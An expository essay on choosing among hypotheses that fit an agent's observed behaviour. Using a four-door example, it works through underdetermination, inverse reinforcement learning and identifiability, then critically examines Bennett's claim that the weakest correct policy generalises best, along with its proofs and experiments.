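# Choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits an agent's behaviour

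## Why do many policies fit the same behaviour?

Inferring a rule from behaviour means working back from a finite record of what an agent did to the policy or purpose that produced it. Kang (2026) gives typical examples in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. A labour economist watches workers choose between job offers to learn what they value. An engineer has logs of expert helicopter pilots and wants a machine to fly as they do. The inferred rule has to cover situations outside the record, and different rules can fit everything in the record but disagree about those situations.

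Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence does not settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits one orange with eight apples, two with six, three with four, or four with two. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) quotes John Stuart Mill making the general point in the nineteenth century. Mill wrote that a hypothesis is not probably true just because it accounts for all the known phenomena, since two conflicting hypotheses sometimes both do so, and there are probably many more that nobody has thought of.

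### Four doors

An agent moves around a building with four doors, A, B, C and D. At each door it can go left or right. An observer sees it go left at A and B, and never sees it at C or D.

A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does, or may do, in each situation. The simplest kind fixes one direction per door, which makes 2⁴ = 16 policies. The four that have the agent going left at both A and B fit the record. Economists and machine-learning researchers mostly use a probabilistic form, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define as a probability for each available action in each state. Under this definition, infinitely many policies fit, because the chances of a left turn at C and at D can each be any number from 0 to 1.

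The four plain policies split evenly on the open questions. Two send the agent left at C and two send it right, so consistency with the record doesn't predict what the agent will do there. A prediction requires something besides the data, which machine-learning researchers call bias, a neutral term in their usage. Gordon and DesJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples.

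A *hypothesis* is a candidate description of the policy, or of the goal behind it, that someone checks against observed behaviour. It need not specify what the agent does at every door. "Left at A and B, anything at C and D" is a valid hypothesis, and it treats the policy as a constraint on what the agent may do. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett uses the word "policy" in this sense.

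The *extension* of a hypothesis is the set of completed behaviours it permits. If a complete behaviour is one direction for each of the four doors, "always left" permits exactly one, and "left at A and B, anything at C and D" permits four. *Weakness* is the size of the extension, so a weaker hypothesis rules out less. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) builds statements from a finite *vocabulary* of basic facts, and the extension of a statement is the set of all consistent statements that contain it, including partial ones. If the eight basic facts are "left at A", "right at A" and so on, the weaker hypothesis has nine completions, because a statement can put left, right or nothing at each of C and D. "Always left" still has one completion, itself, so the ranking is the same.

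If a hypothesis fits whenever it permits what the agent did, then the weakest one that fits is "anything at any door", which permits all sixteen behaviours. Bennett's definition excludes it, because a correct policy must permit exactly the correct outputs in the situations already known. Applied to the doors, this means treating left as the only acceptable move at A. That is a strong conclusion to draw from seeing the agent turn left there, since it may also have been free to go right.

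### Four ways to choose

One answer is to take the shortest hypothesis that fits. "Always left" takes two words of English, and the weaker hypothesis takes ten. *Description length* is the number of symbols or bits needed to state a hypothesis in a given language. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) defines a description language as a function from hypotheses to strings, and a hypothesis's description length as the length of its string. Description length therefore depends on the language as well as the hypothesis. In the eight-fact vocabulary, "always left" needs four facts and the weaker hypothesis needs only two, so the weaker hypothesis is now the shorter one. *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, is a more general measure of the same kind, but it still requires someone to choose a programming language.

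Another answer is to take the weakest hypothesis that fits, and leave C and D open. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) expresses this as the razor that explanations should be "no more specific than necessary", and supports it with a proof that assumes all tasks are equally likely.

A probabilistic policy calls for a different measure. *Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For the move at a single door it is

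H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over left and right. With logarithms to base 2, a certain move has an entropy of 0 bits, a 90–10 split has about 0.47, and an even split has 1, the most that two options allow. If the record fixes left at A and B, the fitting policy with the greatest entropy sends the agent left there and has it toss a fair coin at C and D. Each of the four behaviours in the weaker hypothesis's extension then has a probability of one quarter. Rawat and Rust trace the reasoning to the physicist E. T. Jaynes: among the policies consistent with the behaviour, choose the one least committed to structure that the data do not require.

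The remaining answer is to keep every hypothesis that fits. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) defines this set, the *version space*, as the part of a hypothesis space consistent with all the examples so far. Manski defends a similar approach in economics, where researchers can work out what follows from all the hypotheses the evidence allows and make decisions without accepting any single one. For door C, the probabilistic policies that fit give a chance of going left anywhere between 0 and 1, so the range doesn't yet help predict what the agent will do there.

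Weakness, entropy and the version space all favour neither left nor right at C, but they differ once the agent is seen there. Suppose it goes left ten times in a row. The weaker hypothesis allowed either move, so it still fits. The greatest-entropy policy, taken as a literal description of the agent, gave ten straight lefts a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the observer has good reason to recompute it. An observer who kept all the plain policies can now rule out those that go right at C. Depending on who is using it, a fifty-fifty policy can express a claim that the agent may go either way, or the observer's ignorance of which one way it goes.

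### From actions to a policy, and from a policy to a goal

Nothing so far concerns what the agent is after. The usual way to bring that in is a *Markov decision process*, a model with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another given an action, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *reward function* gives a number for each situation and action, representing what the agent is trying to obtain. The best policy is the one that maximises the expected discounted total,

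E[ r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward and β the discount factor.

In the building, the states are the doors and the actions are left and right. Going left at A leads to B, and going left at B leads back to A. Going right leads from A to C and from B to D, and either turn at C or D leads back to A. If every left turn is worth 1 and β is 0.9, an agent that goes back and forth between A and B collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and no policy does better.

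Two gaps now separate the record from the goal. The first is between the observed actions and the whole policy. Part of this gap is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with longer observation. An agent that goes left at A nine times in ten will show only left turns over ten visits about 35% of the time, but over fifty visits only about 0.5% of the time. Longer observation doesn't help with C and D, because with this corridor layout, an agent that always goes left at A and B never reaches them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, in general, even unlimited samples of an optimal agent's behaviour reveal its policy only in the states it visits. An agent that sometimes slips is more informative, because if it takes every action with some probability, a long enough record covers every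 door it can reach. Otherwise, the observer can place the agent at C and see what it does.

The other gap is between the policy and the goal, and it can remain even when the policy is known completely. Suppose the observer has seen the agent at all four doors many times, and it always goes left. At every door, the left-hand passage is lit and the right-hand one is dark. A reward of 1 for turning left explains the policy, and so does a reward of 1 for taking the lit passage. No further observation can separate the two while the lamps stay where they are. If someone moves the lamps to the other side, an agent rewarded for turning left will keep going left, but one rewarded for taking the lit passage will start going right. Counting the unknowns also suggests that the policy is not enough to identify the reward, since a reward function for the doors has eight numbers, one for each door and direction,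 and a probabilistic policy has only four free numbers from which to recover them.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. It needs an assumption about how rewards turn into actions, because an agent that preferred the dark and always picked the worse of its two options would also go left every time. The *planner* is the map from a reward function to a policy, and it represents how well or badly the agent pursues its reward. Fixing the planner does not narrow the rewards to one. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) considers three standard planners, one perfectly optimal and two that choose better actions with higher probability. Under each of them, a set of rewards fits the policy even when the policy is known exactly.

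Manski's distinction between statistical imprecision and identification helps separate these gaps. Imprecision shrinks as the sample grows, while an identification problem persists however large the sample gets. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data would fix it uniquely, up to differences stated in advance. (Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so few people object to leaving the scale unspecified.) The agent's habits at A are identifiable from watching it at A, but its habits at C are not identifiable until it is observed there. Its reward is not identifiable from behaviour in this building, though watching the agent again after the lamps have moved would give the observer some information about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *transient* underdetermination, by the evidence available at present, from *permanent* underdetermination, by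 all possible evidence. Which kind applies to the goal behind a policy depends on whether "all possible evidence" includes behaviour in other buildings.

### What the inference is for

Skalse and colleagues observe that ambiguity about a reward is harmless whenever every reward that fits the agent's behaviour leads to the same outcome in the observer's intended use.

A predictor needs probabilities for the agent's actions in the situations that will arise. If the agent will keep circling between A and B, the record is enough. If building work is about to send it through C, the predictor needs probabilities for its actions there too. "Always left" and the greatest-entropy policy both provide them, but "anything at C" does not.

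An imitator has to act, so it needs one acceptable move in every state, but it doesn't need to know how likely the agent is to choose each move. At C, the imitator can go either way if the agent would accept both directions, but it may make a mistake if only left is acceptable. Copying also becomes risky when the environment changes. Lazzati and Metelli consider demonstrations that experts gave in a simulator, for a machine that must work in the real world under different dynamics or extra constraints. The observed policy can fail there, and the hope is that the expert's reward would transfer better.

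A helper needs to know the goal, or at least enough of it to tell which changes the agent would welcome. Being certain that the policy is "always left" doesn't help someone decide where to put the lamps. Rawat and Rust give an example from Google Maps, which used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and then used the estimates to recommend routes. They report a 16–24% improvement in route quality. Their other example is Danish car tax. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has seldom varied the rate much, so past behaviour offers little direct evidence of what a cut would do. Economists estimated car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, and used those preferences to predict what the same people would buy under other rates.

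## What is the argument that the weakest hypothesis generalises best?

Bennett's argument is about inferring a policy from a record of behaviour, not the goal behind the policy. A learner has seen some cases of a task and must choose a policy before seeing the rest. Several policies handle the known cases perfectly, and Bennett argues that the one with the largest extension is the most likely to handle the whole task. The proof works by counting, so it depends on how a task and a correct policy are defined.

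### States, statements and tasks

The formalism begins with a set of *states*. Each state is one way the environment could be, and only one holds at a time. Bennett assumes nothing about what a state contains. A *declarative program* is a set of states. It is true in the states that belong to it and false in all others, so it works like a fact rather than code that is executed.

The eight facts used so far for the doors describe whole behaviours, with one direction for each door. They can't describe an agent that is standing at A but hasn't moved yet, and Bennett's tasks need such a description. Here, a state is therefore a snapshot of the agent making one move at one door. There are eight snapshots: left at A, right at A, left at B, and so on. The program "left" is the set of four snapshots in which the agent turns left. "At A" contains two snapshots, and "no right turn at A" contains seven,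 because only one snapshot makes it false.

Eight states give 2⁸ = 256 possible programs. The vocabulary is the finite set of programs the learner can use. Suppose it has these eight: "at A", "at B", "at C", "at D", "left", "right", "no right turn at A" and "no right turn at B". A *statement* is any set of programs from the vocabulary that can all be true in the same state. For example, "at A" and "left" together make a statement, but "at A" and "at B" don't, because the agent is never at both doors at once.

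Each member of a statement's extension is a *completion* of that statement. The worked example in the 2023 paper does not count partial statements, and leaving them out here too makes the doors example easier to follow. That leaves eight full statements, one per snapshot, each containing every fact in the vocabulary that holds in that snapshot.

A *task* consists of a set of inputs, I, and a set of correct outputs, O. An input is a statement, usually incomplete. The possible outputs are the completions of the inputs, and the correct outputs are a subset of these. In Bennett's chess example, an input is an unfinished sequence of moves from which white can still win, and a correct output is a continuation that ends with white winning. In the door example, the known inputs are "at A" and "at B". They have four possible outputs, a left and a right turn at each door, and the observer takes the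 two left turns to be correct.

A policy, in this formalism, is also a statement. It is a set of facts that restricts how the agent may complete an input. Given an input, the agent must choose an output that completes both the input and the policy. Write E(x) for the extension of x. A policy π is *correct* for a task when

E(I) ∩ E(π) = O.

This is the earlier requirement that a policy permit exactly the correct outputs in the known situations.

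Two policies meet this condition at the doors. One is the single fact "left", which amounts to "always left". It permits four outputs, a left turn at each door. The other combines "no right turn at A" with "no right turn at B". It permits six outputs, namely the left turns at A and B and either turn at C and D. (The earlier counts for these two hypotheses were one and nine, because a completion was then a plan for the building and is now a single move. The ranking is the same.)

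A task is a *child* of another, its *parent*, if the parent has all of the child's inputs and correct outputs, plus at least one more input. The task with inputs at A and B is a child of the task that also has inputs at C and D, with whatever moves are correct there. *How to Build Conscious Machines* (Bennett, 2025) gives the example of taking the turns from home to the office, which is a child of the broader task of finding one's way around. An organism's past is likewise a child of the task that covers its whole life.

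Learning means choosing a correct policy for the child and hoping that it is also correct for the parent. The learner needs a rule for ranking policies, which Bennett calls a *proxy*. Under the weakness proxy, the learner chooses the policy with the larger extension, and under the description-length proxy, it chooses the statement with fewer facts.

### The sufficiency proof

Bennett's first proposition is that choosing the weakest correct policy is sufficient to maximise the probability of generalising from a child task to an unknown parent.

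The proof first collects into a set N all the outputs that do not complete any known input. These outputs can arise only in situations outside the known task. At the doors, N has four members: left at C, right at C, left at D and right at D. "Always left" permits two of them, and the other policy permits all four.

Any difference in weakness between correct policies has to come from N. Inside the known task they all permit exactly the same outputs, the members of O, so

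|E(π)| = |O| + |N ∩ E(π)|,

where the bars mean "the number of members of". For "always left" this is 4 = 2 + 2, and for the weaker policy it is 6 = 2 + 4.

The next step counts the unseen tasks. The learner doesn't know which outputs in N will turn out to be correct. Any subset of them might, which makes 2^|N| possibilities, or sixteen for the doors. A policy can cope with a given subset if it permits everything in it. The number of subsets made up entirely of permitted outputs is 2^|N ∩ E(π)|. If all tasks are equally likely, the probability that the policy generalises is therefore

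2^|N ∩ E(π)| / 2^|N|.

"Always left" scores 4/16 because it generalises only if the further correct outputs are left at C, left at D, both, or neither. The weaker policy scores 16/16. Each unseen output that a policy rules out halves its score, so the correct policy with the largest extension is the most likely to generalise.

A policy that makes no commitment at C or D gets a suspiciously high score of 16/16 because the count treats a policy as successful whenever it permits all the correct outputs. This is looser than the exact match required by the definition of a correct policy. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) revise Bennett's proof in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, crediting Nora Belrose with noticing that the original miscounted the tasks. Their version treats tasks with the same correct outputs as equivalent and gives the same ratio.

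### The necessity proof

The second proposition is that, to have the best chance of generalising, a learner *must* rank policies by weakness or by a measure that gives the same order, such as weakness multiplied by a positive constant.

A policy that is correct for the parent task must permit all of the parent's correct outputs, so its extension must be at least as large as that set. Suppose both moves are correct at C and only left is correct at D. With the left turns at A and B, that makes five correct outputs. "Always left" permits four, so it can't be correct for this parent. The learner doesn't know how many correct outputs the parent has, and the policy with the largest extension is the most likely to be large enough. Bennett concludes that the learner has to choose the weakest policy.

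A policy must permit enough outputs to generalise, but permitting enough doesn't guarantee that it will. It could permit five outputs and still leave out one of the five that matter, so a policy more likely to meet this minimum isn't necessarily more likely to generalise. The ratio from the sufficiency proof fills this gap, if one accepts it. It rises with every additional output a policy permits, so only the weakest policy reaches the maximum.

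Bennett infers from the two propositions that no other proxy can do at least as well as weakness on every pair of child and parent tasks and better on at least one. Bennett accepts that another proxy may still do better on "cherry-picked" combinations, but argues that it would then have to do worse across the uniform distribution of all tasks.

### Why assume that all tasks are equally likely?

In 2023 Bennett defined the distribution over tasks as uniform without giving a reason, then gave one in the 2024 paper. Bennett argues there that the environment makes only one kind of value judgement, that some things exist and others don't, and is otherwise impartial. Goals are value judgements too, so a theory meant to hold in every environment shouldn't favour some goals over others, and a uniform distribution over tasks expresses that impartiality. In the thesis, Bennett calls any other choice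 an "unnecessary assumption".

In the door example, treating the sixteen subsets of N as equally likely is the same as tossing a separate fair coin for each unseen move to decide whether it is correct. The agent's left turns at A and B then carry no information about C. Most observers would expect some regularity, and would think a left turn at C more likely after seeing two left turns elsewhere. The uniform distribution rules out that expectation from the start. Even if it is meant to describe an impartial environment, using it means making a definite assumption that the known and unknown parts of a task are unrelated.

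A later paper, *The Wrong Razor* (2026), relaxes the assumption somewhat. According to its abstract, the weakest correct policy is optimal when unseen requirements are *exchangeable*, meaning roughly that the probability of a set of requirements doesn't depend on which particular outputs are in it. This allows for worlds in which few outputs are correct, or many, but it still doesn't allow what happened at A to make a left turn at C more likely than a right turn.

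### Bennett's razor

Bennett presents a rival to Ockham's razor: explanations should be "no more specific than necessary". The informal argument is that nobody knows which possibilities will come about, and a less specific statement contradicts fewer of them.

When one extension contains another, this reasoning needs no assumption about how tasks are distributed. The weaker policy permits everything that "always left" permits, so any event that contradicts the weaker policy also contradicts "always left". The uniform distribution matters when neither extension contains the other. For example, a rich enough vocabulary can express both "left at A, B and C, anything at D" and "left at A and B, right at C and D". The first permits three of the four unseen outputs and the second permits two, so by Bennett's count their chances of generalising are 8/16 and 4/16. Someone with a reason to expect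 right turns beyond B could sensibly prefer the second.

The razor differs from a preference for short explanations, though the two are easy to confuse. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, a survey of the field, describes simplicity as a property of form and weakness as a property of function. The length of a policy depends on how someone writes it down, while its weakness depends on what it allows. Bennett's example is "all things are blue crabs", a short and simple sentence that rules out almost everything, whereas a long and complicated utterance can assert nothing at all.

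The 2023 paper gives a formal example in which the shorter of two policies is less likely to generalise than the weaker one. Its vocabulary is eleven letters, and its language has six full statements, each a set of letters. The inputs {a, b} and {e, b} have three completions between them, of which two are correct. Two policies permit exactly those two: {z} and {j, k}. The policy {z} is shorter, but the letter z appears in no other statement. The letters j and k appear together in two further statements, so {j, k} is weaker, with an extension of four statements compared with two for {z}. Three statements lie outside the known task, and by the ratio in the proof, {z} has a 1/8 chance of generalising and {j, k} has a 4/8 chance.

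The door example follows the same pattern, since "always left" takes one fact to state and the weaker policy takes two. With the earlier set of eight facts, the weaker hypothesis was also the shorter one, so whether the two rules conflict depends on the vocabulary.

### What about an answer that leaves everything open?

The weakest correct policy at the doors predicts nothing about C and D, so it can't be wrong about them, but it doesn't help an observer who wants to know what the agent will do at C.

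*Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (Bennett, 2026) contains a more recent theorem that shows what this kind of policy is good for. The paper renames weakness "freedom", because people disliked the old name, and applies it to generative models, which produce outputs such as text or images. A policy permits one or more outputs in each context. If it permits *a* outputs in a context, that context contributes a factor of 2ᵃ − 1, the number of non-empty sets of those outputs. The policy's weakness is the product of these factors over all contexts. If doors are contexts and turns are outputs, "always left" has a weakness of 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The policy that permits both turns at doors C and D has a weakness of 1 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 9, which matches the nine completions counted earlier.

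Bennett then assumes that each unseen context will require some non-empty set of outputs, with every such set equally likely. Among policies that are correct in the known contexts, the probability that a policy permits every required output is exactly proportional to its weakness. At C the required outputs could be left, right or both, and the same goes for D, which gives nine equally likely cases. "Always left" permits the required outputs only in the case where both doors require left alone, so its probability is 1/9. The open policy permits the required outputs in all nine cases.

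Bennett acknowledges that this test does not penalise extra outputs in unseen contexts. A theorem about exact correctness there would also need to specify which outputs are forbidden. The same paper calls a generator *complete* if it can produce every valid output, and *sound* if it produces only valid ones. The theorem covers only completeness. A policy that allows both turns at C is certain to be complete there, but it is sound there only if both turns are valid.

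The distinction matters once the agent has to move. The rule for using a policy is to choose one of the outputs it permits, and at C the open policy permits both turns. Under the uniform assumption of the 2023 proof, each turn at C has a one-half chance of being correct, so a learner that follows the open policy by tossing a coin will turn correctly half the time, and so will one that follows "always left". The two policies are therefore equally likely to produce a correct turn, under the same assumption that makes one of them four times as likely as the other to generalise.

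The weaker policy leaves a learner room to adapt. If a learner is choosing a policy for its own behaviour and expects more guidance when it reaches C, it can follow that guidance without giving up the policy. Bennett mostly has learners of this kind in mind, including living organisms that must adapt to new circumstances. The weaker policy is much less useful for predicting another agent. It leaves open what the agent will do at C, which accurately reflects the predictor's ignorance but doesn't reduce it.

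Before any task is known, the statement most likely to generalise is the empty one, which permits everything. Bennett accepts this because a learner with no information has no reason to assert anything. Once the left turns at A and B are known to be the correct outputs, Bennett's exact-match requirement rules out the empty statement, but it constrains a policy only at those two doors.

Commitments beyond those situations have to come from the vocabulary. Suppose the observer now places the agent at C, sees it go left, and takes that to be the only correct move. The two-fact policy is no longer correct, because it permits a right turn at C. The vocabulary has no fact "no right turn at C", so the policy can exclude that turn only by including the fact "left", which also commits the agent to going left at D. The weakest correct policy now makes a prediction about D, where nobody has seen the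 agent. If someone adds "no right turn at C" to the vocabulary, the weakest correct policy no longer makes that prediction.

Bennett's discussion of the Apperception Engine, a program by DeepMind researchers that infers rules from sequences of observations, shows how vocabulary matters in a real system. The engine uses a language tailored to such sequences and considers only rules that hold universally. Bennett attributes its success to the weakness of those rules, and treats the tailored language as a choice of vocabulary. Bennett thinks the method can work well, but only for tasks that the vocabulary can describe in this way. A language of that kind for the doors might be able to express "left at every door" but not an exception for C. The weakest correct policy would then be "always left", which would predict a left turn at C after two observations. Bennett's experiments with binary arithmetic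 also show that the weakest policy need not be empty. A policy passed only if it reproduced the correct outputs exactly, and the weakest policies passed more often than the shortest.

Bennett argues that vocabularies must be finite because a bounded physical system can hold only a finite amount of information. But a finite vocabulary can still express the open policy, as eight facts were enough to do so. Bennett's way of comparing vocabularies doesn't favour those that leave it out either. In the thesis, Bennett scores a task in a given vocabulary as the size of the weakest correct policy's extension minus the number of known correct outputs, and prefers the vocabulary with the higher score. With the left turns at A and B as the known outputs, the vocabulary that can express the open policy scores 6 − 2 = 4. Without the two "no right turn" facts, the weakest correct policy is "always left",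 and the vocabulary scores only 4 − 2 = 2, even though it is the one that yields a prediction about C.

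## Do the proof and the experiments hold up?

In his proof, Bennett counts a policy as successful if it permits every correct output, but a correct policy must also permit no other outputs. Weak policies lose their advantage under this stricter test.

### Counting with an exact match

Suppose a policy π is correct for the known task, whose inputs are I. Now add some new inputs, so that the full set is J. The policy is correct for the larger task only if

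O = E(J) ∩ E(π).

This equation determines O, so among all the parent tasks with inputs J, π is correct for exactly one. The same is true of every other policy that was correct for the known task, whatever the size of its extension. Each of these policies is correct for one parent for each way of adding inputs, so they all generalise to the same number of parents. If all tasks are equally likely, they all have the same chance of generalising.

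Adding the inputs "at C" and "at D" gives sixteen possible sets of correct moves at those doors. "Always left" exactly matches only the set consisting of a left turn at C and a left turn at D. The open policy, which permits either turn at both doors, exactly matches only the set of all four moves. Each policy has a 1/16 chance of being correct for the parent, instead of the 4/16 and 16/16 in Bennett's count.

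The necessity proof relies on size instead. Its reasoning is that a policy that permits too few outputs can't generalise, and the weakest policy is the most likely to permit enough. But under exact matching, a policy can also fail by permitting too many. For example, if left is the only correct move at C and D, the open policy permits two moves that it shouldn't.

Bennett is still right that no other proxy does at least as well as weakness on every task and better on at least one. But the same is true of the opposite rule, which picks the policy with the smallest extension, because whenever two rules choose policies with different extensions, each does better than the other on some parent task.

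### Do the newer proofs repair it?

In *Optimal Policy Is Weakest Policy* (2025), Bennett concedes that flaws in the earlier formal presentation "undermine the optimality claims", and offers alternative proofs. Bennett's thesis draws on that paper and gives a revised argument in ten steps. Bennett assigns each policy a "policy task", the largest task whose correct outputs are everything the policy permits, and then assumes that a policy correct for a task is also correct for that task's children. If so, the learner should choose the policy whose policy task has the most children, which is the weakest policy.

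The assumption about children doesn't follow from the definitions, because a child task can leave out some of its parent's correct outputs. Suppose both turns are correct at C and D, so the open policy is correct. One child of this task has the inputs "at A", "at B" and "at C", with left as the only correct move at each. The open policy permits a right turn at C, so it isn't correct for the child.

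The revised proof also arrives at the old ratio, by treating tasks with the same correct outputs as equivalent. For example, two tasks can both have left turns at A, B and C as their correct outputs. In one, the third input is "at C", and the open policy fails, as before. In the other, the third input is a finished statement that already describes a left turn at C. The definition allows this, and the open policy is correct because there is nothing to complete. The proof counts the two tasks together as one success. A policy can earn a success this way whenever it permits all the correct outputs, so the grouping brings back the looser test.

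*The Wrong Razor* has a theorem that is easier to defend because it concerns unseen *requirements*. A policy meets a requirement by being compatible with it, and extra permissions don't count against the policy. According to the theorem, if the requirements are exchangeable, the weakest correct policy is Bayes optimal, meaning it has the best expected result under the assumed probabilities.

A short calculation shows why a result of this kind holds. Suppose there are n unseen outputs, of which a policy permits m. Exactly k of the n will be required, and every set of k is equally likely. The probability that the policy permits them all is

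C(m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. This never falls as m rises. If two of the four moves at C and D are required, "always left" permits both with probability 1/6, and the open policy permits both with certainty. The learner doesn't need to know k, since the weaker policy does at least as well for every value of it. Bennett's original assumption, that all sixteen sets are equally likely, is therefore stronger than this conclusion needs.

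Under these conditions, a learner has good reason to choose the weakest policy if the aim is to avoid ruling out something it will need. The theorem doesn't show that this policy accurately describes what is correct or what another agent will do.

### No free lunch

The tie under exact matching is an example of a more general result. In the 1990s, the mathematician David Wolpert proved the *no free lunch theorems* for learning. They show that if every possible rule is equally likely, all learning methods have the same expected error on cases outside their training data. The result also depends on other conditions, such as a measure of error that doesn't favour some answers over others.

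The four plain policies that fit the left turns at A and B show how this works. An observer who predicts another left turn at C is right in two cases out of four. So is an observer who predicts that the agent will now turn right. More observations at other doors wouldn't help either of them, because a uniform distribution treats the doors as unrelated. (A similar theorem applies to inferring an agent's goals.)

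This result appears not to apply to weakness because Bennett's count penalises a policy for forbidding a correct move but not for permitting an incorrect one. Under the uniform distribution, "always left" makes an average of one error of each kind across C and D. The open policy never forbids a correct move, but it permits an average of two incorrect ones. Both policies average two errors, so if the two kinds count equally, neither policy is better.

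More generally, let q be the probability that an unseen move is correct, F the cost of forbidding a correct move, and P the cost of permitting an incorrect one. Permitting the move has the lower expected cost when

qF > (1 − q)P.

When q is one half, this reduces to F > P. A uniform distribution can therefore justify preferring weaker hypotheses if the learner loses more by closing off a good option than by leaving a bad one open. But to predict which way an agent will turn at C, the observer has to assume that some patterns of behaviour are more likely than others.

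### The {z} and {j, k} example

Bennett's formal case against description length compares two policies, {z} and {j, k}, in a language of six full statements. {z} is shorter and {j, k} is weaker. But the example depends on counting only those six statements, and Bennett's definition adds many more by treating every subset of a statement as a statement. {z} and {j, k} are not among the six themselves, so they can serve as policies only if the language includes such subsets.

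Counting the subsets reverses the order. The letter z appears in two of the six statements, each with seven letters. Each of these two statements has 2⁶ = 64 subsets that include z, because each of the other six letters can be included or omitted. Sixteen of those subsets belong to both statements, so the extension of {z} has 64 + 64 − 16 = 112 members. The same method gives only 77 for {j, k}.

The policy {j}, which Bennett doesn't list, is also correct if {z} and {j, k} are, because the letter j appears in both correct outputs and not in the one incorrect completion of the known inputs.

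| Policy | Length | Extension among the six statements | Extension including all subsets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| {z} | 1 | 2 | 112 |
| {j, k} | 2 | 4 | 77 |
| {j} | 1 | 5 | 158 |

The weakest of these policies, {j}, is also one of the two shortest, however length is counted. A learner that prefers short policies might still pick the other, {z}, so the example shows that a shortest policy need not be the weakest. It doesn't show that the learner has to choose a longer policy to get the weakest one.

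A more basic problem with including all the subsets is that no policy then matches the correct outputs exactly. The policy {z} no longer does, because the statement {a, b, z} completes the input {a, b} and satisfies {z} but isn't one of the two correct outputs. The example works only if outputs must be full statements.

With that restriction, the doors are a better example, because the shortest correct policy there is "always left" rather than the weaker one. Bennett is therefore right that the two rules can conflict, although the published example doesn't show it.

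### A task with no correct policy

*A Reply to "Is Complexity An Illusion?"* (Simmons, 2024) describes a simple classification task that no policy in Bennett's formalism can complete. A box is either red or blue, and the classifier has to name its colour. The vocabulary has four facts: the box is red, the box is blue, a typical person would call it red, and a typical person would call it blue. The correct output for the input "is red" is "is red, called red", and the correct output for "is blue" is "is blue, called blue".

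Simmons's vocabulary allows all four facts to be true at once, so there are sixteen statements and sixteen possible policies. Simmons shows that none of these policies is correct, and supplies a program that checks all of them except the empty one, which is easy to rule out by hand. The empty policy permits all twelve completions of the inputs, but only two are correct, and each of those has two facts. A policy with one fact permits six or eight completions. A policy with two facts always permits a completion with three facts, which is never correct. Policies with three or four facts rule out both correct completions.

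Some of this problem arises because the vocabulary allows a box to be red and blue at the same time. But making the colours exclusive wouldn't solve it, because a policy is a list of facts that must all hold, whereas "if it is red, call it red; if it is blue, call it blue" is a pair of conditional instructions.

Simmons suggests that a policy could instead be a set of statements, one for each class. This would work if the two colours were mutually exclusive and the two names were too. But in the original vocabulary, it would still permit "is red, called red, is blue", which isn't a correct output.

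Bennett replies in the thesis that one can add a fact that distinguishes the classes. For example, "the name matches the colour" would be enough if the colours and names were exclusive and only full statements counted as outputs. Similarly, "no right turn at A" expresses the conditional instruction at the doors as a single fact. So the formalism can represent such tasks, but only if the vocabulary already contains the rule or the parts needed to build it. A learner without those facts can't acquire the rule by choosing a weaker policy.

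This also affects the claim about a uniform distribution over tasks. In the revised proof, Bennett assumes that the parent task has at least one correct policy. In the door example, that assumption rules out fourteen of the sixteen possible sets of correct moves at C and D. "Always left" is correct for one of the two that remain, and the open policy is correct for the other. Each policy now has a one-half chance of generalising, so they are still tied.

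### The arithmetic experiments

Bennett also compared the two rules on binary addition and multiplication. Each example was an eight-bit string, with four bits for a pair of numbers from 0 to 3 and four for their sum or product. Each operation had sixteen correct strings. In each trial, a program deleted the bit at one position from all sixteen strings, and the task was to restore it.

The program received between 4 and 14 of the correct strings as examples. It then searched for the weakest policy and the shortest policy that fitted them, and tested both on all sixteen. A policy passed only if it permitted all the correct strings and no incorrect ones. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples, with fewer trials when there were more examples because those trials took longer. The table gives the share of trials in which each policy passed, with 95% margins of error.

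| Operation | Examples | Weakest policy | Shortest policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Addition | 6 | .11 ± .039 | .10 ± .037 |
| Addition | 10 | .27 ± .064 | .13 ± .048 |
| Addition | 14 | .68 ± .106 | .24 ± .097 |
| Multiplication | 6 | .05 ± .026 | .01 ± .011 |
| Multiplication | 10 | .16 ± .045 | .08 ± .034 |
| Multiplication | 14 | .46 ± .061 | .21 ± .050 |

With six addition examples, the results show no meaningful difference between the rules. With fourteen examples, the weakest policies did much better at both operations, by more than sampling error can explain.

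In Bennett's 2023 paper, the weakest policies passed at 110–500% of the rate of the shortest ones, which is an improvement of 10–400%. Bennett's later survey of artificial general intelligence and conference summary, *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results*, both wrongly give the improvement as 110–500%. The lowest and highest ratios both come from the trials with six examples, and the fivefold difference is between pass rates of 5% and 1%. With ten or fourteen examples, the weakest policies passed 2 to 2.8 times as often as the shortest.

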